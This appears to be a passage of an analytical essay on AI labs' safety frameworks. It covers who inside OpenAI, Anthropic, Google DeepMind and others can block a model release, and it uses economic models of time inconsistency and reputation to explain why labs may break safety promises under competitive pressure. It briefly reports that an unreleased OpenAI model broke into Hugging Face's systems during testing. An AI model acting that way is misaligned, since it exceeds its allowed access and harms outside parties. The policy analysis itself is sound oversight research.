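# Internal safety officers and the credibility of AI labs' safety commitments under competitive pressure

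## What have AI labs promised, and who inside them can say no?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Since 2023 they have been publishing promises about what they will do if one of their models turns out to be dangerous. For example, a lab may promise to test each new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold the model back until certain safeguards work. A safety commitment is a public promise to do or not do something for safety. Labs collect their commitments in a frontier safety framework, a company document that states the danger thresholds, the safeguards each one requires, and who decides.

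Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that published such frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI risks. The frameworks have different names and differ considerably in substance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists recurring features, such as conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability appears before safeguards are in place, and some form of internal and external oversight.

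Some of these commitments now have legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice and submitting a framework to the EU's AI Office.

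To apply a framework, someone has to judge from the test results whether a model has crossed the threshold, and someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The labs give that work to people on their own payroll. A safety officer is a person or body inside the lab whose job is to judge whether a safety commitment applies and whether the lab has met it. The safety staff are everyone who does that work.

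In a hypothetical case, a lab had planned to release its newest model in three weeks, but the model has done so well on internal hacking tests that the staff who run them think it has passed the most serious threshold in the lab's framework. The safety staff want two more months. Two days ago, however, a rival released a model about as good, and customers have begun to switch. Who decides whether to delay the release?

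OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level, the first of the company's models to get that label. In the meantime, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company did not say who made that decision.

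The rival in the example matters because it makes waiting more damaging to the lab. Without a competitor, a lab that delays a release by two months loses two months of revenue. If a rival is already selling, the lab may also lose customers permanently, and perhaps the staff and investors who follow the leader. Competitive pressure is this increase in what a lab gains by moving fast when a rival is close behind or ahead. A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders have reason to expect the lab will keep even when doing so hurts the lab. If a lab keeps its promise by holding back a model nobody wants to buy, outsiders learn almost nothing about whether it will keep that promise when a rival launches.

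### Four ways to say no

A safety officer's "power to block" a model can mean at least four different powers. They differ mostly in what happens if the officer does nothing.

An officer with the power to advise writes a recommendation for someone else, who makes the decision and may or may not have to hear the officer out. If the officer has the power to approve, the lab can't go ahead without their signature, so they can block a release by doing nothing. An officer with a veto can cancel a decision that other people have made, but the decision stands if the officer does nothing. The officer therefore has to find out about it in time and then act against colleagues who have already made up their minds.

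Stopping work that is already running is another separate power, and it is easy to overlook because most public argument is about launches. But a model can do damage before it is launched. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, during testing. An officer who could only block releases would have had no power to stop that test.

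All four are worth less if the person the officer disagrees with can replace the officer. So for each lab it helps to know who judges whether a threshold has been reached, who makes the final decision, who appoints the safety officer, who can remove them, and who they report to.

### OpenAI

The governing text is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April of that year. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Next Web adds that outside organisations are to be involved. No new version had appeared publicly by late November 2026, so the 2025 text still applies. In that text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra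 reached Critical before the update.

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each field has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model at the Critical level opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI promises to apply safeguards during the development of these models as well, and to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

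Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper testing first. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

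The group then sends all its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI adds, "for the avoidance of doubt", that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster".

So the Safety Advisory Group mainly advises, and it can't hold up anything the chief executive wants to go ahead with. It does have the last word on a few smaller matters, such as whether the framework covers a model when the case is ambiguous. It also approves the threat models (written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm) from which OpenAI derives its thresholds. Because these powers let the group control what counts as dangerous, it has some say over what reaches the chief executive.

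Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for one year and Leadership may reappoint them, so a chief executive who wants to replace a member can let the term end instead of dismissing them. OpenAI says the short terms provide both continuity and fresh perspectives. That is a reasonable aim, but longer, staggered terms would also achieve it and would make members less dependent on the person whose launches they assess. Leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after the group makes a recommendation.

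The process formally takes rivals' releases into account. When the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field, provided that it has rigorously confirmed this, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it discloses the change publicly, and it stays more protective than the other developer. These conditions are substantive, but the people who would judge whether OpenAI has met them also want to release the model.

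If OpenAI's chief executive overruled the group, employees could ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive material. The public would learn less. OpenAI promises to publish its testing and its reasons for releasing a major model, but it may redact or summarise them. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public might never know that the group had said no.

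The board sits above the chief executive, and OpenAI's arrangements at this level are stronger than the framework alone would suggest. OpenAI (2024) set up a Safety and Security Committee of its board to make recommendations to the full board, with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. Later that year, OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations, the first of which concerned independent governance, and Altman left the committee. OpenAI (2025) described the committee's role as overseeing major model releases. Under the framework, the committee can review Leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or impose a different course.

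OpenAI's safety committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, and it reached agreements with both. Under those agreements, the committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but may observe its meetings.

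On paper this is a good veto, because the chief executive does not choose the people who hold it and a state official has an interest in whether it survives. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the agreements took effect, so the two boards were less separate than they look on the organisation chart. The committee is also made up of part-time directors, who depend on the company's management and staff to tell them when there is something to veto. If the Safety Advisory Group gives its approval, or if nobody writes the report, the committee may have no reason to act. Its express power covers releases, so for a training run it would have to rely on its more general right to demand safety measures, or on the board's right to impose a revised course.

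OpenAI's latest public account of its process is a little looser than the framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to outside customers. This requires approval well before launch, but OpenAI doesn't specify who gives it. It writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment in scope. The word "may" makes it unclear whether that is still true, though perhaps this is just loose drafting in a blog post.

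OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists to satisfy the Californian and European rules. In announcing it on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. For who decides about a release, the newer document refers readers to the appendix of the older one. It also lists the people who may propose changes to its own text, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the board committee "for oversight", a weaker term than "approval", and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days.

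In July 2026, as head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke was leaving, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a Wired account. In a memo to staff, chief research officer Mark Chen blamed faster training and shorter release cycles for "bigger coordination challenges around safety". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he said the reorganization would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions.

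In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. But an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed and that the leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Nobody disputes that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risk areas, and the former head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, has moved to a narrower job on AI self-improvement.

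It is hard to judge from outside whether the reorganisation weakens anyone's ability to say no. There is a decent case for it, because a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and people who work next to the engineers hear about problems sooner. But the safety staff now report through an executive who is also responsible for research, and if no single team owns the threshold judgement, no single team has to answer for it. The reorganisation left the formal powers unchanged, since the Safety Advisory Group only ever advised, but it may well have changed the reports the group receives.

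### Anthropic

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a named post for overseeing it, which OpenAI's framework lacks. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, is responsible for ensuring that the company designs and carries out the policy properly. The details below come from the version in force through 2025 and may have changed when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

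Under that text, when a model came near a threshold, staff wrote a capability report and sent it to the chief executive and the officer. The two jointly made the final decision on whether the model had reached the threshold and, later, whether the safeguards were adequate. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board first. The officer also reviewed major contracts for consistency with the policy, received reports from staff who thought the company was breaking it, and had to notify the board promptly of serious breaches. Complaints about the officer could go to a director instead.

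The officer shares this power to approve a release with the chief executive. The natural reading is that the lab needs both signatures, so the officer can block a release by withholding his. But Anthropic did not write down what happens if the two disagree. The board might settle it, or the chief executive might win, as chief executives usually do when they disagree with someone who works for them. In the situation at the start of this section, with the rival's model already on sale, the release would depend on how that disagreement was settled.

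The policy also gave the officer no special protection, such as a fixed term, a rule that only the board could dismiss the officer, or a separate pay arrangement. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A founder understands the models and is much harder to push aside than a hired compliance manager, but Kaplan also helps build the models, which could make him less independent.

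The Long-Term Benefit Trust is outside Anthropic's management, and its trustees hold no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. Under the 2025 policy, the trustees saw the same decisions and reports as the board before a deployment went ahead, and the board had to consult them before changing the policy.

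The trust cannot approve or veto a model, but it has indirect influence because trustees choose directors, directors can replace the chief executive, and the chief executive shares the release decision with the officer. This may work well for setting a company's direction over years, but it is a slow way to stop a launch three weeks away. Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement if a large enough supermajority votes for it. OpenAI's board committee has more direct power over a single release than the trust does. Anthropic's officer, who takes part in the decision and whose name is on it, has a better position than anyone on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

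### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and staff must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, for any model that reaches one. Under the 2025 versions, the company could make such a model generally available only after the appropriate corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate. This approval power is firmer than the authority OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group.

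The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework listed several bodies that might handle a case, including an AGI Safety Council inside Google DeepMind and a Trust and Compliance Council at Google, but did not specify which would handle which case. These bodies are made up of the company's own senior people. Google DeepMind did not explain in the framework how anyone joins or leaves them, or what happens if a council says no and the chief executive disagrees. It has no single safety officer and no outside body comparable to OpenAI's Foundation committee or Anthropic's trust. Google DeepMind is a division of a listed company, so Google's management and the board of its parent, Alphabet, have the final say on an important product, as they do on any other.

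The other three labs said less in the frameworks they published in 2025. At Meta, research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as necessary, and a leadership team then asks for more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the model. Microsoft leaves the decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. xAI wrote that it would make a "risk owner" responsible for reducing the risk in each area of danger, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over a model, but it did not clearly give these owners the right to refuse a release.

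In all three cases, the people who can say no are managers of the business or people those managers choose. This doesn't necessarily make them careless, but it means outsiders can't tell from the published text who could have stopped a given model, or what personal consequences they would have faced for doing so.

### How the frameworks compare on paper

The most thorough comparison so far comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with the reasoning behind it, a suggestion for improvement and a quotation where one existed. The criteria cover four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance, which covers who decides and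 who checks.

The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure companies against what a mature high-risk industry would do, and Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural for a field this young. A more useful comparison is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied, for every criterion, the best practice that any of the twelve had already adopted. That is three times the median.

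Two of the criteria directly concern who can say no. The first is whether the company has an executive risk officer, a senior person whose main job is risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail, and the other eight companies scored 0%. The second is internal audit, meaning staff who check whether the company follows its own rules and who are independent of the people they check. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

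The study grades documents, so it can miss a capable risk officer whom a company's framework never mentions. OpenAI comes close to this, since it has employed a head of preparedness but its 2025 framework does not describe the post. A framework may also describe an officer who has little influence in practice. Anthropic's 75% records that the company wrote down the role and its duties, but SaferAI did not observe what happens when the officer disagrees with the chief executive. The scoring also involves judgement and rewards the presence of a commitment more than its quality. It predates the 2026 revisions, so Anthropic's score in particular applies to a text the company has since replaced.

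Despite those limits, the study is good evidence of what outsiders can hold a lab to, since they have only the text. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most serious steps, including a pause in development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, as OpenAI does in its clause on rivals. If every lab may relax its standards once another has, standards can fall without any lab breaking a promise.

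Governance is also where the labs could improve most easily. A company that matched the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%, a wider gap than under any of the other three headings. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because labs can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still be in development. That seems right, since companies have long known how to give a risk officer a fixed term and direct access to the board, but nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model would deceive its developers.

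## Why would a lab that meant its promise break it later?

Better governance rules would give outsiders more to hold a lab to, but they wouldn't guarantee that the lab follows them when it has a lot to lose by doing so. Even a lab that meant its promises might later break them. Economists showed in the 1970s that a government can announce a plan sincerely, learn nothing new, keep the same values, and still find later that it no longer wants to carry the plan out.

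### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build somewhere else. But they can work out that the government will protect families once they live by the river, because by then the levees are the better choice. So people build there, and army engineers then build the levees.

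Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today is no longer the one the same actor wants to carry out later. In Kydland and Prescott's simplest model, what people do in the first of two periods depends on the policy they expect in the second. A planner who chose once and for all would take that effect into account, but one who chooses again in the second period ignores it because people have already made their first-period decisions.

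In Kydland and Prescott's model, the later planner takes the whole future into account and pursues an objective that everyone in the society agrees on, so neither short-sightedness nor selfishness is the cause. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed how surprising it is that the problem arises even among households with identical tastes. The result was a large part of the work that won Kydland and Prescott the Nobel Prize in 2004.

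A lab that promises to pause at a danger threshold is in a position similar to the government's. Because people believe the promise, cautious researchers take jobs there, customers sign contracts, and legislators hold off on regulating it for a while. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the lab has already received most of those benefits and would mostly lose by pausing.

### The lab's choice in numbers

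Suppose, in arbitrary units, that outsiders' belief in the promise is worth B = 50 to the lab, in trust, staff and lighter regulation. Later, one of the lab's models reaches the threshold. If the lab ships it, the lab gains g but takes on an expected loss of h = 40 from harms such as lawsuits and lost customers after an accident. If it had promised to pause, it also loses R = 20 in reputation by shipping. Pausing has a payoff of zero.

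With the rival behind, g = 30. Shipping would lose the lab 10 even if it had promised nothing, so it pauses. With the rival ahead, g = 100, and breaking the promise gains the lab 100 - 40 - 20 = 40. B isn't in that sum because the lab already has it. Even if outsiders could punish the lab by taking back all 50 instead of the 20, it would still gain 10 by shipping.

The table shows the lab's total in each case, and the average if the two cases are equally likely.

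| | Rival behind | Rival ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Promise believed and kept | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Promise believed, then broken if the rival is ahead | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Promise not believed, and broken if the rival is ahead | 0 | 40 | 20 |

Before it knows whether the rival will be ahead, the lab prefers a promise it is sure to keep, worth 50, to no promise, worth 30, so it wants to be bound. Once the rival is ahead, it wants to be free to break the promise. Outsiders can work this out, so they expect the lab to pause only when the rival is behind, when it would have paused even without the promise. Since the promise doesn't change what the lab does, they have no reason to reward it, and the lab can't get the 50 even though it sincerely wanted to earn it.

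In this example, a lab does worse by making a promise nobody believes than by keeping quiet, provided it still incurs the full R for breaking it. But if outsiders extend just a fifth of the trust, or 10 out of 50, the lab does equally well either way. With any more trust it does better by promising, even though it will break the promise whenever the rival is ahead. Outsiders therefore learn little from a promise alone about which sort of lab made it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argued that explicit commitments can't by themselves signal ethical intent, and that it matters how easily a company could send the same signal without the behaviour behind it. Costly signals are harder to fake, but Rosenstock warned that a company may not be able to send them and stay competitive.

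Some labs wouldn't want to bind themselves even if they could. A lab that puts the chance of its rival being ahead above five in six would do better on average by staying free, since 60 times that chance is more than 50. So the labs that expect to be behind have the least reason to seek a binding promise.

The 40 for h leaves out harm to people outside the lab. If a released model helped someone shut down a hospital network, most of the loss would fall on people who had no say in the launch. Suppose the expected loss to them is 200. The lab's own calculation doesn't change, and with the rival ahead it still ships. This differs from time inconsistency, because even a lab that could bind itself to a promise might promise too little. Liability would add some of the outside harm to h, though California's fines are probably too small to add much for companies this size. Leaders who care about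 strangers will count more of the harm even without liability, but they may also believe that the world is safer with their lab in front, which raises g.

This lab will keep its promise when the rival is ahead only if breaking it carries an added penalty of at least 40. Giving the decision to a cautious officer might create that penalty, and so might a law. Governments already use patent law to bind themselves in this way. As Kydland and Prescott pointed out, once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but few people would seriously propose that, because inventors would expect it and have less reason to invent.

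OpenAI writes in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab. A lab would ask for this whether it wanted to be bound itself or mainly wanted its rivals bound, and outsiders can't tell which from the text.

### When reputation is enough

The example so far treats R as a fixed sum, but a lab that expects to need trust again has more to lose. Barro and Gordon (1983) studied this in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, for a central bank that promises low inflation. Surprise inflation can lower unemployment for a while and shrink the real value of government debt, so the bank is always tempted. Barro and Gordon called the gain from cheating today the "temptation" and the discounted loss from public distrust tomorrow the "enforcement". The bank keeps its promise if the enforcement is at least as large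 as the temptation.

In their model, the bank's loss in each period is (a/2)π² - b(π - πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much a surprise helps. Without a commitment, the bank chooses inflation of b/a. People expect that, so there is no surprise and nobody gains from the inflation. The ideal rule is zero inflation, but if the bank breaks it, it gains b²/(2a) now and loses the same amount one period later. Since the bank discounts the later loss, it always breaks the rule.

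Reputation can still support a weaker promise. If q is what one unit of next period's benefit is worth to the bank today, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 - q)/(1 + q). A patient bank with q = 0.9 can hold inflation to about 5% of the level without commitment, while a bank with q = 0.5 can hold it only to a third of that level. These formulas assume that distrust lasts one period. Longer punishments would enforce stricter promises, but Barro and Gordon had no satisfactory way to determine which length people would settle on.

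The same reasoning applies to the lab if it faces its choice again with every generation of models. In each round, a trusted lab that keeps its promise gets 50 and a distrusted lab expects 30, so distrust lowers its payoff by 20 a round. When the rival is ahead, the lab gains 60 by shipping, not counting any loss of reputation. One round of distrust isn't enough to deter it from shipping, and three rounds only just offset the gain, even if the lab values later rounds as much as the current one. If distrust is permanent, the lab keeps its promise as long as it values each round at least three quarters as much as the one before.

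Repeated dealings can keep a lab to its promise when the lab is patient, the gain from breaking the promise is limited, and outsiders would notice the breach. Small, frequent promises, like publishing test results with each release, probably meet these conditions. A promise to hold back the most capable model anyone has built is much less likely to meet them.

One possible reason is that the lab's horizon is too short. In Barro and Gordon's model, a chance that the game ends has the same effect as impatience. Suppose a lab believes there is a one-in-three chance that the next generation of models will settle the race, or that its own money will run out. Even if it is otherwise perfectly patient, it then loses only 40 from permanent distrust, less than the 60 it gains by shipping.

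A promise is even harder to sustain when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that round, so everyone expects one. The lab then has nothing to protect by keeping its promise in the round before, so everyone expects a breach there too, and so on back to the first round. Barro (1986), in *Reputation and monetary policy*, listed the need for an endless horizon as a shortcoming of the earlier model.

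*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that reputation can matter even in games that end, if there is a little uncertainty about what the players want. If outsiders think a lab might be the type that always keeps its word, an opportunistic lab gains by behaving like that type. This helps in the early rounds, but the most dangerous models are likely to come in the last ones. An opportunist would also have behaved well until then, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks that a lab will keep its word.

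A decisive prize also gives a lab more reason to break its promise. If the first lab to automate AI research could take most of the market, g at that threshold might be 1,000 instead of 100. A lab has only so much trust to lose, and may not need much of it after winning outright.

Outsiders may also miss the breach. They see the launch, but usually not the argument about whether the model crossed the threshold. If the lab judges that its model fell just short, outsiders see no broken promise. If outsiders catch only half of all breaches, permanent distrust deters only a lab that values each round at least six sevenths as much as the one before. Barro and Gordon considered a similar case, in which people can't fully separate the central bank's choices from bad luck. The public then withdraws its trust whenever inflation passes some level, which sometimes punishes an honest bank, so very long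 punishments become harmful. A careful lab could likewise lose trust after an accident that was nobody's fault, while a careless lab avoids accidents by luck.

Experiments give mixed support to reputation as a substitute for commitment. For *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment* (2018), Duffy and Heinemann paid students to play Barro and Gordon's game as central bankers and as the public. They found reputation "a poor substitute for commitment", with higher inflation and lower welfare than when the central banker had to commit first. Letting the banker announce an intended policy helped somewhat, but the benefit seemed to fade as players gained experience. Publishing the banker's choices afterwards didn't bring welfare close to the level under commitment either.

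An earlier experiment by Arifovic and Sargent was more encouraging. In three quarters of their sessions, the policymakers eventually found the low-inflation policy and kept to it for some time, though some slid back. Duffy and Heinemann think the difference may come from timing. Their central bankers saw what the public expected before acting, while Arifovic and Sargent's did not and so couldn't surprise the public on purpose. A lab at its threshold already knows how much trust it has received, so Duffy and Heinemann's version is the closer match. Students setting monetary policy in a game are still in a very different position from executives facing a launch date, so their experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

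### Changing a plan in good faith

The best defense of the labs is that changing a plan after learning something isn't bad faith. People who wrote thresholds in 2023 had never seen a 2026 model, and they will have got some thresholds wrong. A lab that kept a useless test because it had promised to would waste effort that could go into a better one.

This is consistent with the theory. Kydland and Prescott noted that a plan can make each action depend on what the planner observes. "Pause if the model can carry out this attack unaided" is such a plan. If better tests show that the model can't, the lab can lift the pause and still follow the plan.

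A plan can even allow for emergencies. In one version of Barro and Gordon's model, the best rule permits high inflation when it is most useful, for example in a war. To keep that option, the central bank must hold inflation below what people expect in calmer times, which may cause a recession. A lab could write a similar escape clause, a condition stated in advance under which it may set a commitment aside. Outsiders would have better grounds to trust the clause if the lab had already given up a gain by pausing, say a gain of 10 from shipping when g was 50.

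Barro (1982) noted in *Inflationary Finance Under Discretion and Rules* that a simple rule captures some of the benefit of commitment but gives up flexibility that is sometimes desirable. The loss may be smaller than this suggests. In Duffy and Heinemann's experiment, the players coped better with economic shocks under commitment than under any of the flexible arrangements.

Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026 and OpenAI is rewriting its own, so outsiders need a way to tell whether a lab is revising its promise or breaking it. They could start by asking which of the lab's numbers has changed. If new evidence shows that the model is less dangerous, or that the safeguards work better, then h has fallen, and so has the harm to everyone else. That is a reason to ship with or without a rival. If only g has changed, because a rival launched, the lab is in the situation the promise was meant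 to cover.

When a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, releasing another may add little harm. This seems to be the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause on rivals. The argument can be fair, but any lab that wants to release a model can make it. It deserves more weight when the lab wrote it down beforehand with conditions attached, as OpenAI did.

Another useful test is whether the lab would have published the new rule at the start. "We will pause unless a rival is ahead" would have gained the lab in the example nothing, because it describes what the lab would do without any promise. If the new wording would not have earned the trust that the old wording did, the lab has kept that trust after dropping the commitment it was based on.

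A lab is also more believable if it changes a threshold before seeing the next model's scores than if it discovers a flaw in its test a week after the model crosses the threshold. The leaders of the lab with a launch three weeks away might now say that the hacking tests exaggerate the danger. They may be right, but they would be more convincing if they set the pass mark for a harder test in advance and delayed the launch while staff ran it.

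A lab that is really learning should also sometimes find that its rules need to be stricter. If it loosens them five times in a row, and outsiders could have predicted each change from the release calendar, new information probably wasn't the main cause. A lab might object that it deliberately made its first thresholds too strict and always planned to relax them. That is reasonable if it said so when it published them.

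Outsiders can apply these tests only if they can see the evidence. In *What Kind of Transparency?*, Frankel and Kartik (2015) studied a central bank with private information about its aims and about how its policy affects the economy. They found that committing to openness about the policy's effects is desirable, but openness about aims may not be. If that carries over to labs, outsiders would gain more from seeing what the lab's tests measured and how its safeguards held up than from another statement that it takes safety seriously.

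### What one lab could sensibly bind itself to

Labs often don't know whether they can keep a promise when they make it. They expect safety research to make later models safer, but nobody has measured how much protection a month of that research provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked out how this uncertainty affects two promises that look sensible together. A risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A development deadline limits how many months late a lab may reach any new level of capability, so that a rival doesn't take the lead.

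Gan's numbers come from judgements in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. The numbers cover the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 more months, for a total of 30.

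Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements, each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the lab's computing power on safety. The total is 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as that, the work takes more than 30 months and no schedule can keep both promises.

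Gan also found a schedule that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The serious drawback is that customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan's results don't show whether any schedule works when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

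These are illustrations, not forecasts. Many researchers would put the chance of catastrophe far below 75%, although Gan reports that lowering both that figure and the ceiling leaves the productivity bounds unchanged. The promises in the model also come from a regulator, and Gan assumes that the lab complies, so applying the results to a single lab's pledge is an extension. The arithmetic is still relevant to such a pledge. If a lab promises a ceiling and a maximum delay without knowing how productive its research will be, it may be unable to keep both promises. It would then have to break one, probably the ceiling if a rival were close behind.

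A lab that promises only to stay under the ceiling avoids the contradiction but leaves the length of the delay open. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling delays it by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 at half of it, and 52 at a quarter. The less productive the research, the longer the delay and the more time a rival has to get ahead. In the example, g rises the longer the lab keeps its promise.

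A lab could instead promise a fixed share of its computing power for safety research. In the AI Futures Project's example, at least 25% goes to published safety research and at least 70% to customers, which leaves little for building stronger models. With fixed shares, the delay is the same however the research turns out, but the risk varies. The lab knows roughly what it is giving up. Because it starts giving that up immediately instead of at a threshold years away, outsiders can see early on whether it is keeping its promise.

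But a fixed share doesn't guarantee safety. If the research yields nothing, the shares in Gan's scenario raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models. A lab could also relabel ordinary research as safety research, which is hard for outsiders to check.

The timing of a pause also matters. In Gan's baseline, safety research does the most good at the beginning, when the current model is fairly harmless and what the lab learns can make every later model safer. A pause that starts after month 16.7 of the 18 adds more danger than it removes, even if the lab moves its development computing power into safety, because the lab keeps running a very dangerous model during the pause. The best date is later if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. Still, a lab that promises to stop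 only at the last threshold may be promising a pause that comes too late to help much, when it has the most to lose to rivals by stopping.

For a single lab, the most sensible promise is probably conditional. The lab could commit now to giving a set share of its computing power to safety research and to publishing its best measurements of how much that research reduces risk. It could also promise to keep to both a risk ceiling and a maximum delay, but only while the research's measured productivity stays above a stated level, and say in advance which limit it would relax if productivity fell below that level. Outsiders could then check any later change against the promise, provided they trust whoever does the measuring.

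## Can handing the decision to a cautious officer bind the lab?

If a lab can't trust its leaders to pause when a rival is ahead, it could hand the decision to someone who would. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, described the method in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A seller who asks for a high price has a reason to give way if the buyer refuses, since a lower price is better than no sale. But she can send an agent with orders to accept only the high price. If the agent can't change the orders, and the buyer knows it, the buyer gains nothing by waiting for a lower price.

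Schelling also described agents who hold firm for reasons of their own. A driver's threat to go to court over a minor accident may not be believable, because the lawsuit would cost more than it is worth. An insurance company can make the same threat credibly, because it has thousands of other claims to settle and needs a reputation for fighting.

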